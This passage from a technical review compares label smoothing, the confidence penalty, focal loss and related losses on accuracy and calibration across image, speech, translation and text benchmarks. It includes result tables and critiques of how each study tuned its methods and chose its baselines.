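| WMT'14 English–German, no dropout | BLEU | 21.24 | 22.42 | 22.52 |
| WMT'14 English–German, with dropout | BLEU | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.4 |
| TIMIT (speech) | Phoneme error, % | 23.2 | 21.6 | 22.0 |
| Wall Street Journal (speech) | Word error, % | 14.2 | 11.3 | 12.7 |

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation, so higher is better. Lower is better on the other measures. Perplexity is e raised to the average cross-entropy per word. A perplexity of 78 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 78 equally likely words.

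The speech results are the most convincing. On TIMIT, label smoothing lowered the phoneme error rate by 1.6 points and the confidence penalty lowered it by 1.2. The averages come from five training runs and have standard errors of 0.2 to 0.4 points. On the Wall Street Journal recordings, label smoothing cut word errors by a fifth and the penalty cut them by about a tenth. Smoothing towards the frequencies of the output characters (unigram smoothing) did better than both, with a word error rate of 11.0%. The penalty's result is less certain, because it averages only two runs and the error on the validation data fell only from 17.9% to 17.2%.

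The penalty did best in language modelling, where it lowered perplexity from 78.4 to 74.7, twice the reduction from label smoothing. This means that the model gave the correct next word about 5% more probability, as a geometric mean. But perplexity doesn't measure how often the model's first choice is right. Less extreme probabilities can lower perplexity even if the ranking of the words stays the same, so temperature scaling might have given part of the gain. Pereyra and colleagues didn't try it, and they didn't measure calibration on any task.

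The gains on images are slight. The MNIST networks' error counts differ by at most 11 out of 10,000 test images, and each count has an error bar of about six images. The CIFAR-10 gain is 27 images in 10,000, reported without error bars. It disappeared when the training set included altered copies of the images, a common practice called data augmentation. Dropout didn't help in that case either.

Translation shows the same pattern. Without dropout, the confidence penalty and label smoothing each added more than one BLEU point, but dropout alone added more than two. With dropout, the confidence penalty added nothing and label smoothing added 0.11, slightly more than the error bars. Dropout, data augmentation and output penalties all limit overfitting, so once a network has one of them, adding another helps less.

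The abstract's claim that both methods "improve state-of-the-art models" is too strong for some of these tasks. The lowest published perplexity on Penn Treebank was already 66.0, from a model with about a third as many weights, and the lowest phoneme error on TIMIT was 16.7%.

The confidence penalty was also harder to tune. Its best weight ranged from 0.1 on CIFAR-10 to 2.5 in translation. Label smoothing of 0.1 was best on four of the five tasks for which the paper gives a value, and 0.2 was best on TIMIT. Someone starting a new task could therefore use label smoothing of 0.1 without a search, but would need to search for the penalty's weight.

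### Why it might help

Pereyra and colleagues give two reasons why restraining the outputs could improve generalisation. One concerns training examples that the network gets confidently wrong. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is the probability the network gives that class minus the probability the label gives it. If a network gives 0.99 to a wrong class and 0.01 to the labelled one, both gradients have a magnitude of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. If it gives them 0.6 and 0.3, the magnitudes are 0.6 and 0.7. A less confident network therefore changes less in response to a single odd or mislabelled example.

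On MNIST, both methods produced smaller gradients than dropout, and training converged faster. Pereyra and colleagues suggested that the confident errors might have caused the smaller gradients, but they didn't test whether smaller gradients improve accuracy.

A later experiment fits this explanation. *PENEX* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2025) compared several losses, including a new one, on CIFAR-10 and on a noisy version with 10% of the training labels changed at random. Label smoothing raised accuracy by 0.4 points on the original and 2.3 on the noisy version. The confidence penalty raised it by 0.1 and 0.9. Large gradients should do the most damage when labels are wrong, although any method that discourages memorising would probably help in that case.

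The other reason is that a penalty on confidence might preserve information in the probabilities of wrong classes, which show which mistakes would be reasonable. Training that drives all these probabilities towards zero could erase that information. Pereyra and colleagues point to distillation, which trains a small network to copy all of a larger network's output probabilities, including those of the wrong classes.

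Label smoothing can make the features a network learns less useful for other datasets. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, trained a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet with and without label smoothing. They then kept each network's features, the values that feed its last layer, and trained a new linear classifier on them for other datasets. Label smoothing improved accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it from 70.2% to 64.5% on bird species, from 91.0% to 84.8% on flowers and from 92.3% to 92.0% on pets. It also made the features of images in the same class more similar, so the network had discarded some of the differences between those images. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the confidence penalty this way. It treats plausible and implausible classes differently and might preserve more of those differences.

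They also looked for the part of label smoothing that improves accuracy. Up to a constant, label smoothing penalises the gap between the correct class's logit and the average logit:

α (z_y − (1/K) Σₖ zₖ)

where α is the smoothing share. This can be split into the gaps to logits below the correct one and the gaps to logits above it. The second part matters only when the network is wrong, and it then pushes the correct logit further below the wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet with each part alone. Accuracy was 74.2% with neither part, 76.0% with the first, 73.6% with the second and 75.9% with ordinary label smoothing. Penalising the largest logit instead, whether or not it belonged to the correct class, gave 76.1%.

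In this network, then, the benefit came from limiting confidence in correct answers. The confidence penalty ignores the label, so it should also avoid the harmful part of label smoothing, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it in this experiment.

### Translation and summarisation with both methods tuned

Pereyra and colleagues tried only three penalty weights in translation (0.5, 2.5 and 4.5) and found label smoothing slightly better. Meister and colleagues objected that this search was too coarse. They trained many translation models with different penalties from their family, which has label smoothing and the confidence penalty at its two ends, and searched over both the form and the strength. These are the BLEU scores of their Transformer models:

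| Training | WMT'14 German–English | IWSLT'14 German–English | TED talks, French–English | TED talks, Japanese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.1 | 35.7 | 35.2 | 13.8 |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | 31.3 | 36.9 | 36.5 | 15.2 |
| Label smoothing, tuned | 31.7 | 37.2 | 37.5 | 16.2 |
| Confidence penalty, tuned | 31.6 | 37.5 | 37.4 | 15.9 |
| Best in the whole family | 32.0 | 37.5 | 37.6 | 15.9 |

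Scores varied by less than 0.16 between runs that differed only in their random starting point. The two tuned methods were nearly equal, with the confidence penalty ahead by 0.3 on one dataset and label smoothing ahead by 0.3 on another. Both clearly beat training with neither, by about half a point on WMT'14, the largest dataset, and by 1.5 to 2.4 points on the others. On an older convolutional translation model, label smoothing raised the score from 33.2 to 34.6 and the confidence penalty to 34.7.

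The usual smoothing share of 0.1 was too low for all of these models. Meister and colleagues report strengths on a different scale, but the best ones correspond to shares of about 0.26 to 0.49. At the upper end, the correct word has only about half the probability in the target.

The gains were smaller in summarisation. Meister and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a pretrained text model, to summarise news articles and scored it with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words, not necessarily adjacent, that a summary shares with a human-written one. Both methods raised the score from 40.5 to 40.9. The two penalised models had almost the same entropy, 0.19 and 0.20 of the maximum, compared with 0.08 for the model trained without a penalty.

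In translation, BLEU rose and then fell as entropy increased, roughly along a parabola. In the convolutional model, average validation BLEU was 34.3 when entropy was below 30% of its maximum, 35.1 between 45% and 60%, and 34.6 above 75%. By a measure of shared information, entropy explained about 25% of the variation in BLEU on one dataset, while the form of the penalty explained about 5%. Meister and colleagues therefore suggest tuning a model to a chosen entropy.

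The form of the penalty still had some effect. Quality began to decline at a lower entropy with penalties close to label smoothing than with those close to the confidence penalty. The confidence penalty also worked well over a wider range of strengths, so Meister and colleagues consider it easier to tune. That comparison is somewhat biased towards the confidence penalty, because the label-smoothing term is larger and the same change in strength usually affects it more.

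These scores come from beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial translations at each step and keeps the best. Beam search depends mainly on which words are more probable than others, so a model can have very high entropy and still translate well. When the convolutional model instead drew each word at random from its probabilities, the average score fell from 26.0 in the lowest entropy range to 1.5 in the highest. Meister and colleagues point out that lowering the temperature when generating text might fix this.

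The researchers were surprised that the higher-entropy models ranked the words of the human translation lower, on average, even though the models' own translations scored better. However, the human translation became more probable relative to the model's first choice, and that comparison matters more in a search among candidates. The confidence penalty had a weaker effect on ranking.

### A variant for finding names

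In *Confidence penalty, annealing Gaussian noise and zoneout for biLSTM-CRF networks*, Jimeno Yepes (2018) tried a simplified penalty on named-entity recognition, which marks the people, places and organisations in a text. F1 combines the share of marked names that are right with the share of true names that the network finds. With a penalty weight of 1, F1 rose from 91.03 to 91.19 in English and from 86.16 to 86.47 in Spanish. Jimeno Yepes found both gains statistically significant. At weights of 0.1 and 2, the changes in F1 ranged from −0.10 to +0.11.

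The network assigns a probability to each possible labelling of a whole sentence, and there are so many labellings that computing the full entropy would take a lot of computation. Jimeno Yepes kept only the entropy term for the correct labelling. If P is that labelling's probability, the loss becomes −(1 − βP) ln P. When β is 1, this is focal loss with a γ of 1. The improvement is therefore better evidence for focal loss than for the confidence penalty.

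### What became standard

Label smoothing became the standard method. Zhou and colleagues call it prevalent in image recognition and translation, and recent training recipes usually set the smoothing value to 0.1. *TailProp* (2026) trains a new image network on ImageNet for 300 passes through the data, using label smoothing of 0.1, weight decay and several kinds of data augmentation. *Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* (2026) and *VISAI OpenSpeech* (November 2026), a speech recogniser, use the same value. Speech researchers have also refined which wrong answers get the remaining probability. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025) describes a version that gives it to neighbouring characters or words in the transcript, which reduced character errors by nearly 3%.

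Researchers now use the confidence penalty mostly as a baseline. Kladny and colleagues tested it against label smoothing and focal loss on six tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 78.6 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% of labels changed | 72.4 | 74.7 | 73.3 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.3 | 45.1 | 44.9 | 42.8 |
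| PathMNIST (tissue images) | 82.6 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 80.3 |
| ImageNet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 64.7 |
| BBC News (articles) | 96.7 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 97.0 |

Apart from the noisy labels, the differences in accuracy between the first three methods are mostly about as large as the uncertainty due to test set size, which is 0.4 to 0.7 points except on ImageNet. Focal loss lowered accuracy on every image task. Kladny and colleagues chose each method's strength for the lowest validation cross-entropy, not the highest accuracy. On ImageNet they used default strengths, so the penalty's 0.7-point drop in accuracy there may only mean that the default was wrong.

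Zhou and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet has a similar problem. Their 50-layer ResNet reached 76.4% accuracy with plain cross-entropy, 76.6% with the confidence penalty and 76.9% with label smoothing. The penalty had a weight of 0.1. With 1,000 classes, this makes the loss on a known label lowest at a confidence of 0.97. The smoothing share rose from 0.1 to 0.2 during training, which moved that lowest point from a confidence of 0.90 to 0.80. Label smoothing therefore restrained confidence much more strongly, so the result doesn't show which method is better at equal strength.

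Label smoothing raised the ImageNet accuracy of other networks by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The largest gain was for a vision transformer that Zhou and colleagues trained without Mixup and CutMix, two augmentations that combine pairs of images and mix their labels in the same proportion. Mixing the labels also softens them, and most current recipes use both augmentations together with label smoothing.

In *Muon in Vision Transformers*, Southworth, Jiang and colleagues (2026) switched all three methods on and off together and found that the effect depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With the other augmentations in place, the three methods raised accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 74.5% to 81.2% with Muon, a recent optimiser, but by only one percentage point with the more common AdamW. On a collection of plant photographs in which some species are rare,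 they raised accuracy from 76.2% to 80.4% with Muon but lowered it from 71.0% to 63.6% with AdamW.

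## Does penalising confidence improve calibration?

Penalising confidence usually improves the calibration of an overconfident network, but the best evidence for this comes from label smoothing and focal loss. The evidence for the confidence penalty itself is weaker, and in several tests the penalty made calibration worse. All of these methods can also overcorrect and leave a network underconfident.

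### From accuracy to calibration

Pereyra and colleagues wanted better accuracy and never measured calibration. As Larrazabal, Martínez and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy on Erroneous Predictions*, point out, researchers noticed the benefit for calibration later. An influential measurement came in 2019 from Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* Hinton had also worked on the 2017 paper, but the new one tested label smoothing and not the confidence penalty. It reports these ECEs:

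| Task | Network | Cross-entropy | With temperature scaling | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 56 layers | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| ImageNet | Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| English–German translation | Transformer | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

Label smoothing cut the expected calibration error by at least half on every task, with a smoothing factor of 0.05 on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 on the others. Temperature scaling cut it slightly more, although the researchers had done little to tune the smoothing factor on ImageNet.

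In 2020, Mukhoti and colleagues recommended focal loss for calibration. In *The Devil is in the Margin* (2021), Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues described losses that raise entropy, including the confidence penalty, as the state of the art in calibration. They cited the experiments on label smoothing and focal loss, but neither set had included the confidence penalty, so its reputation for calibration rested largely on results from related methods.

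Müller and colleagues also asked whether better calibration explains why label smoothing improves translation. That seemed plausible, because beam search chooses among candidate translations by their probabilities. They varied the temperature of two translation models, one trained with smoothing and one without. Raising the temperature of the unsmoothed model lowered its ECE and slightly raised its BLEU score. That score never reached the smoothed model's, so calibration explains only part of the gain.

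The unsmoothed model also had the lower cross-entropy loss at every temperature, even though it translated worse. One likely reason is that label smoothing reserves some probability for absurd words, which raises the loss but has little effect on which translation the search selects.

### Tight clusters in the last hidden layer

The last layer of a network has a set of weights for each class, which Müller and colleagues call the class's template. The closer an image's activations in the last hidden layer are to a template, the higher that class's logit. Label smoothing encourages the correct logit to exceed each of the others by the same amount, so training moves the image's activations towards the template of its own class and makes them equally distant from the other templates.

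To see this, they projected the activations onto the plane through three templates. The images of each class formed a broad cluster without smoothing. Smoothing made the clusters much tighter and placed them at the corners of a regular triangle. In one plot of two poodle breeds and a fish, the tench, the unsmoothed network placed some poodles closer to the tench than others, and smoothing removed nearly all of that variation.

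The lost information matters for distillation. On MNIST, a large network trained with dropout had a test error of 0.67%, and the small network that copied its probabilities reached 0.74%. With label smoothing instead of dropout, the large network improved to 0.59% but the small one got worse, at 0.91%.

Only the training images formed such tight clusters. On CIFAR-100, new images spread out towards the centre of the triangle, which gave them a full range of confidences. If they had clustered as tightly, images in the same cluster would have had nearly the same confidence, which might have harmed calibration.

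### Focal loss before and after temperature scaling

Mukhoti and colleagues studied how a ResNet becomes miscalibrated on CIFAR-10. They found that the late rise in test loss, which Guo and colleagues had also seen, came entirely from misclassified images, as the network grew more confident in its wrong answers. The rise was much smaller with focal loss.

They then compared training methods on 11 combinations of dataset and network. For focal loss, they set γ to 5 when the predicted probability of the correct class was below 0.2, and to 3 otherwise. The table gives the ECE before and after temperature scaling for some of the combinations.

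| Data | Network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing of 0.05 | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 50 layers | 0.175 → 0.034 | 0.078 → 0.040 | 0.045 → 0.020 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.191 → 0.044 | 0.110 → 0.059 | 0.086 → 0.041 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.044 → 0.011 | 0.021 → 0.021 | 0.019 → 0.011 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | ResNet, 50 layers | 0.153 → 0.055 | 0.152 → 0.065 | 0.018 → 0.018 |
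| 20 News | Convolutional network | 0.179 → 0.024 | 0.048 → 0.025 | 0.069 → 0.022 |
| SST (film reviews) | Tree-LSTM | 0.074 → 0.026 | 0.048 → 0.041 | 0.092 → 0.018 |

Before temperature scaling, focal loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in 10 of the 11 combinations, with a median advantage of 0.105. After scaling, its ECE was lower in all 11, but the median advantage fell to 0.004. Some of these differences are too small to mean much, though those on Tiny-ImageNet and some CIFAR-100 networks are substantial.

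Label smoothing did worse, beating cross-entropy in 10 of the 11 combinations before temperature scaling but losing to it in all 11 afterwards. So a method can improve a network's raw probabilities and still make them harder to correct. Wang and colleagues tested this directly in 2021 with three regularisers.

Mukhoti and colleagues found that stopping training when validation ECE was lowest improved the cross-entropy network's calibration but left it with a significantly higher test error, so early stopping is not an easy alternative.

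### Penalising large logits directly

Guo and colleagues had found that logits in overconfident networks were simply too large. Joo and Chung (2020), in *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, penalised their size directly. They also gave a reason why regularisation that lowers the test loss should help calibration. When a network is wrong, the correct class can have at most the probability that the predicted class leaves over, which is 1 minus the confidence. The average test loss is therefore at least as large as the average, over groups of predictions with similar confidence, of

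−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

where a is the group's accuracy and c its confidence. For any given accuracy, this is lowest when c equals a. A group with an accuracy of 0.90 contributes 0.346 at a confidence of 0.95 and 0.325 at a confidence of 0.90. A low test loss thus limits how badly calibrated a network can be. A high one doesn't imply poor calibration, as the smoothed translation model shows.

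Joo and Chung first tried stronger weight decay. It improved calibration up to a point, but beyond that accuracy fell, and at 30 times the usual strength all the weights shrank to zero. Even the strongest setting that worked left the logits far larger than temperature scaling would have made them.

Penalising the logits directly worked better. On CIFAR-100, four versions of this penalty cut the ECE of a 50-layer ResNet from 0.140 to between 0.047 and 0.078, and raised accuracy from 74.6% to about 76%. Joo and Chung had chosen the penalty strengths for accuracy, not calibration. The penalties also lowered the ECE of BERT, a pretrained language model, from 0.064 to between 0.032 and 0.047 on 20 News, a document classification task.

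The paper reports that its penalties matched or beat temperature scaling, which reached an ECE of 0.084 on CIFAR-100. That baseline is weak, since Müller and colleagues got 0.021 with temperature scaling on a similar network, and Mukhoti and colleagues got 0.034.

### Penalties that spare some outputs

Liu and colleagues object that label smoothing, which in effect penalises the gaps between the largest logit and the others, never stops pushing towards equal logits, at which point the output contains no information. Their margin-based version leaves gaps alone until they exceed a margin m:

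L = −ln p_y + λ Σₖ max(0, maxⱼ zⱼ − zₖ − m)

They fixed λ at 0.1 and chose m on validation data, usually 6 or 10. Take the photograph of a cat with logits 4, 2 and 0 and a margin of 6. Both gaps are below the margin, so there is no penalty. Doubling the logits widens the gaps to 4 and 8, which costs 0.2 and outweighs the 0.12 saved in cross-entropy. With ten classes, confidence can reach about 0.98 before any penalty applies. These are the ECEs without temperature scaling:

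| Data | Cross-entropy | Confidence penalty | Label smoothing | Focal loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.037 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.016 |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 0.068 | 0.056 | 0.052 | 0.084 | 0.028 |
| PASCAL VOC (labelling each pixel) | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.079 |
| 20 News | 0.228 | 0.230 | 0.081 | 0.108 | 0.054 |

The margin method did best on all four, with accuracy close to or above that of the other methods. But cross-entropy followed by temperature scaling reached 0.020 on the birds and 0.030 on 20 News, better than the margin method alone. The margin method followed by temperature scaling gave 0.017 and 0.021.

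The confidence penalty hardly changed the ECE except on the bird dataset. Its weight of 0.1 may have been too small. On 20 News, which has 20 classes, the loss on an example with a known label is lowest at a confidence of 0.999 with this weight, compared with 0.95 with label smoothing of 0.05.

How much a method appears to improve calibration also depends on the baseline. Liu et al. and Mukhoti et al. both trained a 50-layer ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet with cross-entropy, but one group measured an ECE of 0.037 at 65% accuracy and the other 0.153 at 50%. Focal loss therefore looks like a huge improvement in the paper with the higher baseline ECE and a small one in the other.

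Larrazabal and colleagues apply the penalty only to wrong answers. Their networks mark brain lesions or a chamber of the heart in scans by classifying each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as part of the target or not. At each training step, the method adds a term that rewards high entropy only on the misclassified voxels, so the network can stay confident where it is right.

On the brain scans, cross-entropy training gave an ECE of 0.0006. Penalising confidence on all voxels raised it to 0.0041, while penalising it only on misclassified voxels lowered it to 0.0004. A second network design showed the same pattern. This is probably because lesions fill little of the brain, so most voxels are easy. With two classes and the penalty weight of 0.2 used here, the loss on a known label is lowest at a confidence of 0.994, which is too low for voxels that the network almost always gets right.

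The results for the heart are less clear. With cross-entropy, penalising all voxels lowered the ECE from 0.018 to 0.016, and the two selective versions lowered it to 0.015 and 0.017. With the Dice loss, which measures how well the predicted region overlaps the true one, the selective versions lowered the ECE from 0.029 to 0.019 and 0.016, while the full penalty barely helped. The standard deviations are nearly as large as the averages. The selective method also gives no penalty to a network that classifies every training example correctly, however overconfident that network is on new data.

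### One strength for every input

A standard objection to penalising confidence is that it applies the same coefficient to easy and hard inputs. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Selective Learning* that a weak penalty leaves a network overconfident on hard examples, while a strong one makes it underconfident on easy ones.

In Liu and colleagues' tests on Tiny-ImageNet, even slightly too much label smoothing made calibration worse. A smoothing share of 0.05 lowered the expected calibration error from 0.037 to 0.032, but the usual share of 0.1 raised it to 0.065, and 0.3 raised it to 0.180. Accuracy stayed between 65.0% and 65.8% throughout, so someone tuning for accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

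In *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) applied a signed score, positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence, to networks trained by Liu and colleagues. On Tiny-ImageNet, the cross-entropy network was overconfident, but the networks trained with label smoothing, focal loss and the margin method were all underconfident. Label smoothing had an ECE of 0.031, against 0.038 for cross-entropy, so it had mostly replaced overconfidence with underconfidence. On CIFAR-10, only focal loss made the network underconfident.

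Ao and colleagues also found that 9 of 13 pretrained ImageNet models were underconfident before any further calibration. Penalising confidence would tend to make such models more underconfident.

Han and colleagues propose a remedy similar to Larrazabal and colleagues'. In each batch of training examples, they take the share with the highest loss, ignore the labels of those examples and push their outputs towards uniform. The rest get ordinary cross-entropy. They compared this dynamic method with older ones on datasets that include hard examples, and measured these ECEs:

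| Data | Cross-entropy | Confidence penalty | Label smoothing | Focal loss | Dynamic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-80-20 | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.083 | 0.183 | 0.095 |
| CIFAR-8-2 | 0.142 | 0.181 | 0.084 | 0.163 | 0.038 |
| Camelyon (tissue images) | 0.087 | 0.114 | 0.132 | 0.035 | 0.064 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 0.048 | 0.081 | 0.105 | 0.013 | 0.037 |
| ImageNetBG | 0.048 | 0.086 | 0.100 | 0.015 | 0.010 |

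Label smoothing improved calibration on the two CIFAR variants, where cross-entropy was badly calibrated, and worsened it on the other three datasets. This is expected if it lowers confidence by a similar amount everywhere. The confidence penalty didn't improve calibration on any of the five, although the cross-entropy result on CIFAR-8-2 has an error bar of 0.053. The dynamic method was best on two datasets, and focal loss beat it on two others.

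Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, cite a dozen negative reports on training methods meant to improve calibration. They argue that these methods lack a direct theoretical link to calibration error, require retraining and reduce accuracy. Huang and colleagues are themselves proposing a post-hoc method, and their claim about accuracy is too general. In Liu and colleagues' test on bird images, label smoothing raised accuracy from 73.1% to 74.5% and the margin method raised it to 74.6%, while focal loss lowered it slightly.

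## Why did Wang and colleagues say overconfidence need not be feared?

Label smoothing usually gives better raw probabilities than plain cross-entropy, but in all of Mukhoti and colleagues' tests it did worse after both were temperature-scaled. In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Wang, Feng and Zhang argued more generally from this kind of reversal that penalising confidence during training destroys information that post-hoc calibration could have used. If they are right, anyone who can recalibrate a network after training should let it become overconfident first.

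### The reversal

Wang and colleagues trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and an eight-layer convolutional network on the news articles of 20 News. They compared cross-entropy with label smoothing, focal loss and an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the logits' absolute values to the loss. They tried several strengths for each regulariser and kept the one with the lowest raw ECE. The table shows the ECE before and after temperature scaling, averaged over five runs.

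| Data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | L1 penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.030 → 0.007 | 0.018 → 0.014 | 0.019 → 0.012 | 0.010 → 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.064 → 0.010 | 0.027 → 0.025 | 0.029 → 0.027 | 0.030 → 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.195 → 0.014 | 0.023 → 0.014 | 0.081 → 0.039 | 0.023 → 0.021 |
| 20 News | 0.208 → 0.031 | 0.059 → 0.052 | 0.133 → 0.027 | 0.038 → 0.038 |

Cross-entropy had the highest ECE on every dataset before temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10 its ECE was 6.43%, against 2.72% for label smoothing, but scaling cut these to 0.95% and 2.54%. On CIFAR-100 the two were nearly tied after scaling, at 1.35% and 1.37%. On 20 News the L1 penalty had the lowest ECE after scaling, and its accuracy was slightly higher than that of cross-entropy (73.6% against 72.9%).

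The fitted temperatures for the cross-entropy networks were between 1.8 and 4.2. With label smoothing, they were between 0.96 and 1.11, so temperature scaling had almost no effect.

The reversal is less clear with histogram binning. Cross-entropy still had the lowest average ECE on all four datasets, but in 8 of its 12 comparisons with regularisers, the gap was smaller than at least one method's standard deviation across runs. On CIFAR-10, for example, cross-entropy had an ECE of 0.007 and label smoothing had 0.009.

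### Matching the average

Wang and colleagues argue that a regulariser lowers confidence across the whole dataset until the average matches the accuracy, without ensuring that confidence matches accuracy within individual groups of predictions. Part of their evidence comes from training on between 3,000 and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. With more data, accuracy rose and the best strength of each regulariser fell, as expected if regularisers mainly bring average confidence down to the accuracy.

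They also drew reliability diagrams for CIFAR-10 after temperature scaling. The regularised networks were still overconfident in their least confident predictions, especially with label smoothing and the L1 penalty. *AdaFocal (2022)* similarly found that, with focal loss on a 50-layer ResNet, a γ of 4 gave the lowest ECE overall, but no single γ was best at every level of confidence.

To see why one temperature may not fix this, suppose a network sorts images into two classes, with 95% accuracy on the easier half of the images and 60% on the harder half.

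| Network | Confidence on easy images | Confidence on hard images | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Overconfident, at a temperature of 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Penalised | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Penalised, at a temperature of 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.05 |

The penalised network's average confidence, 0.775, already equals its accuracy, but its confidence is too low on easy images and too high on hard ones. Changing the temperature raises or lowers confidence on both together, so even the best temperature barely improves the ECE. The overconfident network started with a higher ECE, but its logits were all too large by the same factor, so dividing them by a single temperature corrects them.

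Histogram binning would calibrate both networks. It would replace confidences of 0.90 with 0.95 and 0.65 with 0.60, because the easy and hard images fall in different bins. This may be why label smoothing nearly caught up after binning on CIFAR-10. If so, much of label smoothing's disadvantage after temperature scaling came from a pattern of confidences that a more flexible method can correct, and only a smaller part could have come from lost information.

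### Do regularised networks forget which images are hard?

Wang and colleagues claim that information about each example's difficulty is lost. Their first evidence comes from following the networks through training. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, they searched for the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test data, to find the best result temperature scaling could achieve at that point.

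With label smoothing, this best possible ECE got worse as training went on, starting around the tenth epoch on SVHN and CIFAR-10. It rose after 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 and 50 on 20 News, when the training schedule cut the step size to a tenth. Stronger smoothing made the rise larger and earlier. The L1 penalty had a similar effect on the image datasets, while strong focal loss kept the ECE high throughout.

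Networks tend to learn easy examples before hard ones. Wang and colleagues conjecture that once a network starts to fit the hard examples, the regulariser is still limiting its confidence in the easy ones, so the two groups end up with similar confidences.

To check this, they recorded a "learned epoch" for every training image in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the epoch from which the network classified it correctly until the end of training. They then plotted each image's largest logit, grouped by learned epoch. With cross-entropy, the logits covered a wide range and partly separated the images learned early from those learned late. Label smoothing and the L1 penalty squeezed the logits into a narrow range where the groups were hard to tell apart. In the CIFAR-10 plots, the scale runs to 34 for cross-entropy but only to 10 for label smoothing.

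A narrow range is harmless by itself because temperature can restore it. If every logit is divided by three, the range becomes three times narrower, and a temperature of one third reverses this. Only the overlap between the groups matters. The histograms show this overlap but don't quantify it, and they show it only for training images. Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing packed the training images of CIFAR-100 into tight clusters while new images spread out, so the overlap could be smaller on the images used to measure calibration.

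ECE also can't show that label smoothing destroys information, because a network that gives every image the same confidence can still have an ECE of zero. Showing this requires measuring refinement error, which reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

*On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (2021) reached a similar conclusion in the same year by decomposing the label smoothing loss. It argues that the added term only lowers the confidence of all predictions, which brings the confidence levels of correct and incorrect predictions closer together.

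### A loss that encourages confidence

If penalising confidence makes a network harder to recalibrate, rewarding it might help. Wang and colleagues first tried label smoothing and norm penalties with negative strengths, but even very small values gave extremely low accuracy or made training fail. They had more success with an inverse focal loss:

L = −(1 + p_y)^γ ln p_y

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. Focal loss has a minus sign inside the brackets, so the inverse version gives more weight to well-fitted examples instead of less. With γ at 2, it multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by 0.70 when p_y is 0.1, by 1.2 when p_y is 0.5 and by 3.2 when p_y is 0.9. At 0.9, focal loss would leave only 3% of the gradient.

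As expected, inverse focal loss made raw calibration worse than cross-entropy in most cases. The results after recalibration were mixed:

- On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it had a lower ECE than cross-entropy after temperature scaling.
- On SVHN, cross-entropy was already hard to beat.
- On 20 News, the smallest dataset, focal loss with a γ of 1 was best after temperature scaling, and a strong inverse focal loss lowered accuracy.
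- With histogram binning, inverse focal loss beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 but lost to it on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

Wang and colleagues' results support a weaker claim about encouraging confidence than about regularisers. Encouraging confidence helped with both correction methods on CIFAR-100, but only with temperature scaling on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the best loss depends on the dataset.

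The later method *AdaFocal* uses inverse focal loss for a different purpose, to raise confidence where a network is underconfident, which it does through its larger gradients on well-fitted examples. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) describes it as surprising that focal and inverse focal loss both have a record of improving calibration, since they weight examples in opposite ways. Part of the explanation is that focal loss mostly improves the raw probabilities of overconfident networks, while Wang and colleagues saw the benefit of inverse focal loss only after recalibration.

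### Weak points in the experiment

Wang and colleagues chose the regularisation strengths by raw ECE on the test data, which makes the regularisers look better than they should before recalibration. This choice may put them at a disadvantage after recalibration, because the strength that gives the best raw probabilities need not be the best one to combine with temperature scaling. A network whose average confidence already matches its accuracy also tends to have a fitted temperature near 1, so the temperatures alone are weak evidence about whether information was lost.

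This objection mostly fails for label smoothing, because the epoch curves cover five strengths and the weaker ones did better after temperature scaling. Careful tuning would therefore mostly have brought label smoothing closer to plain cross-entropy. The objection is more serious for focal loss. The main comparison on 20 News used a γ of 5, which cut accuracy from 72.9% to 59.2% and gave a higher ECE than cross-entropy after scaling. In the later experiment, focal loss with a γ of 1 had the lowest ECE of all the losses.

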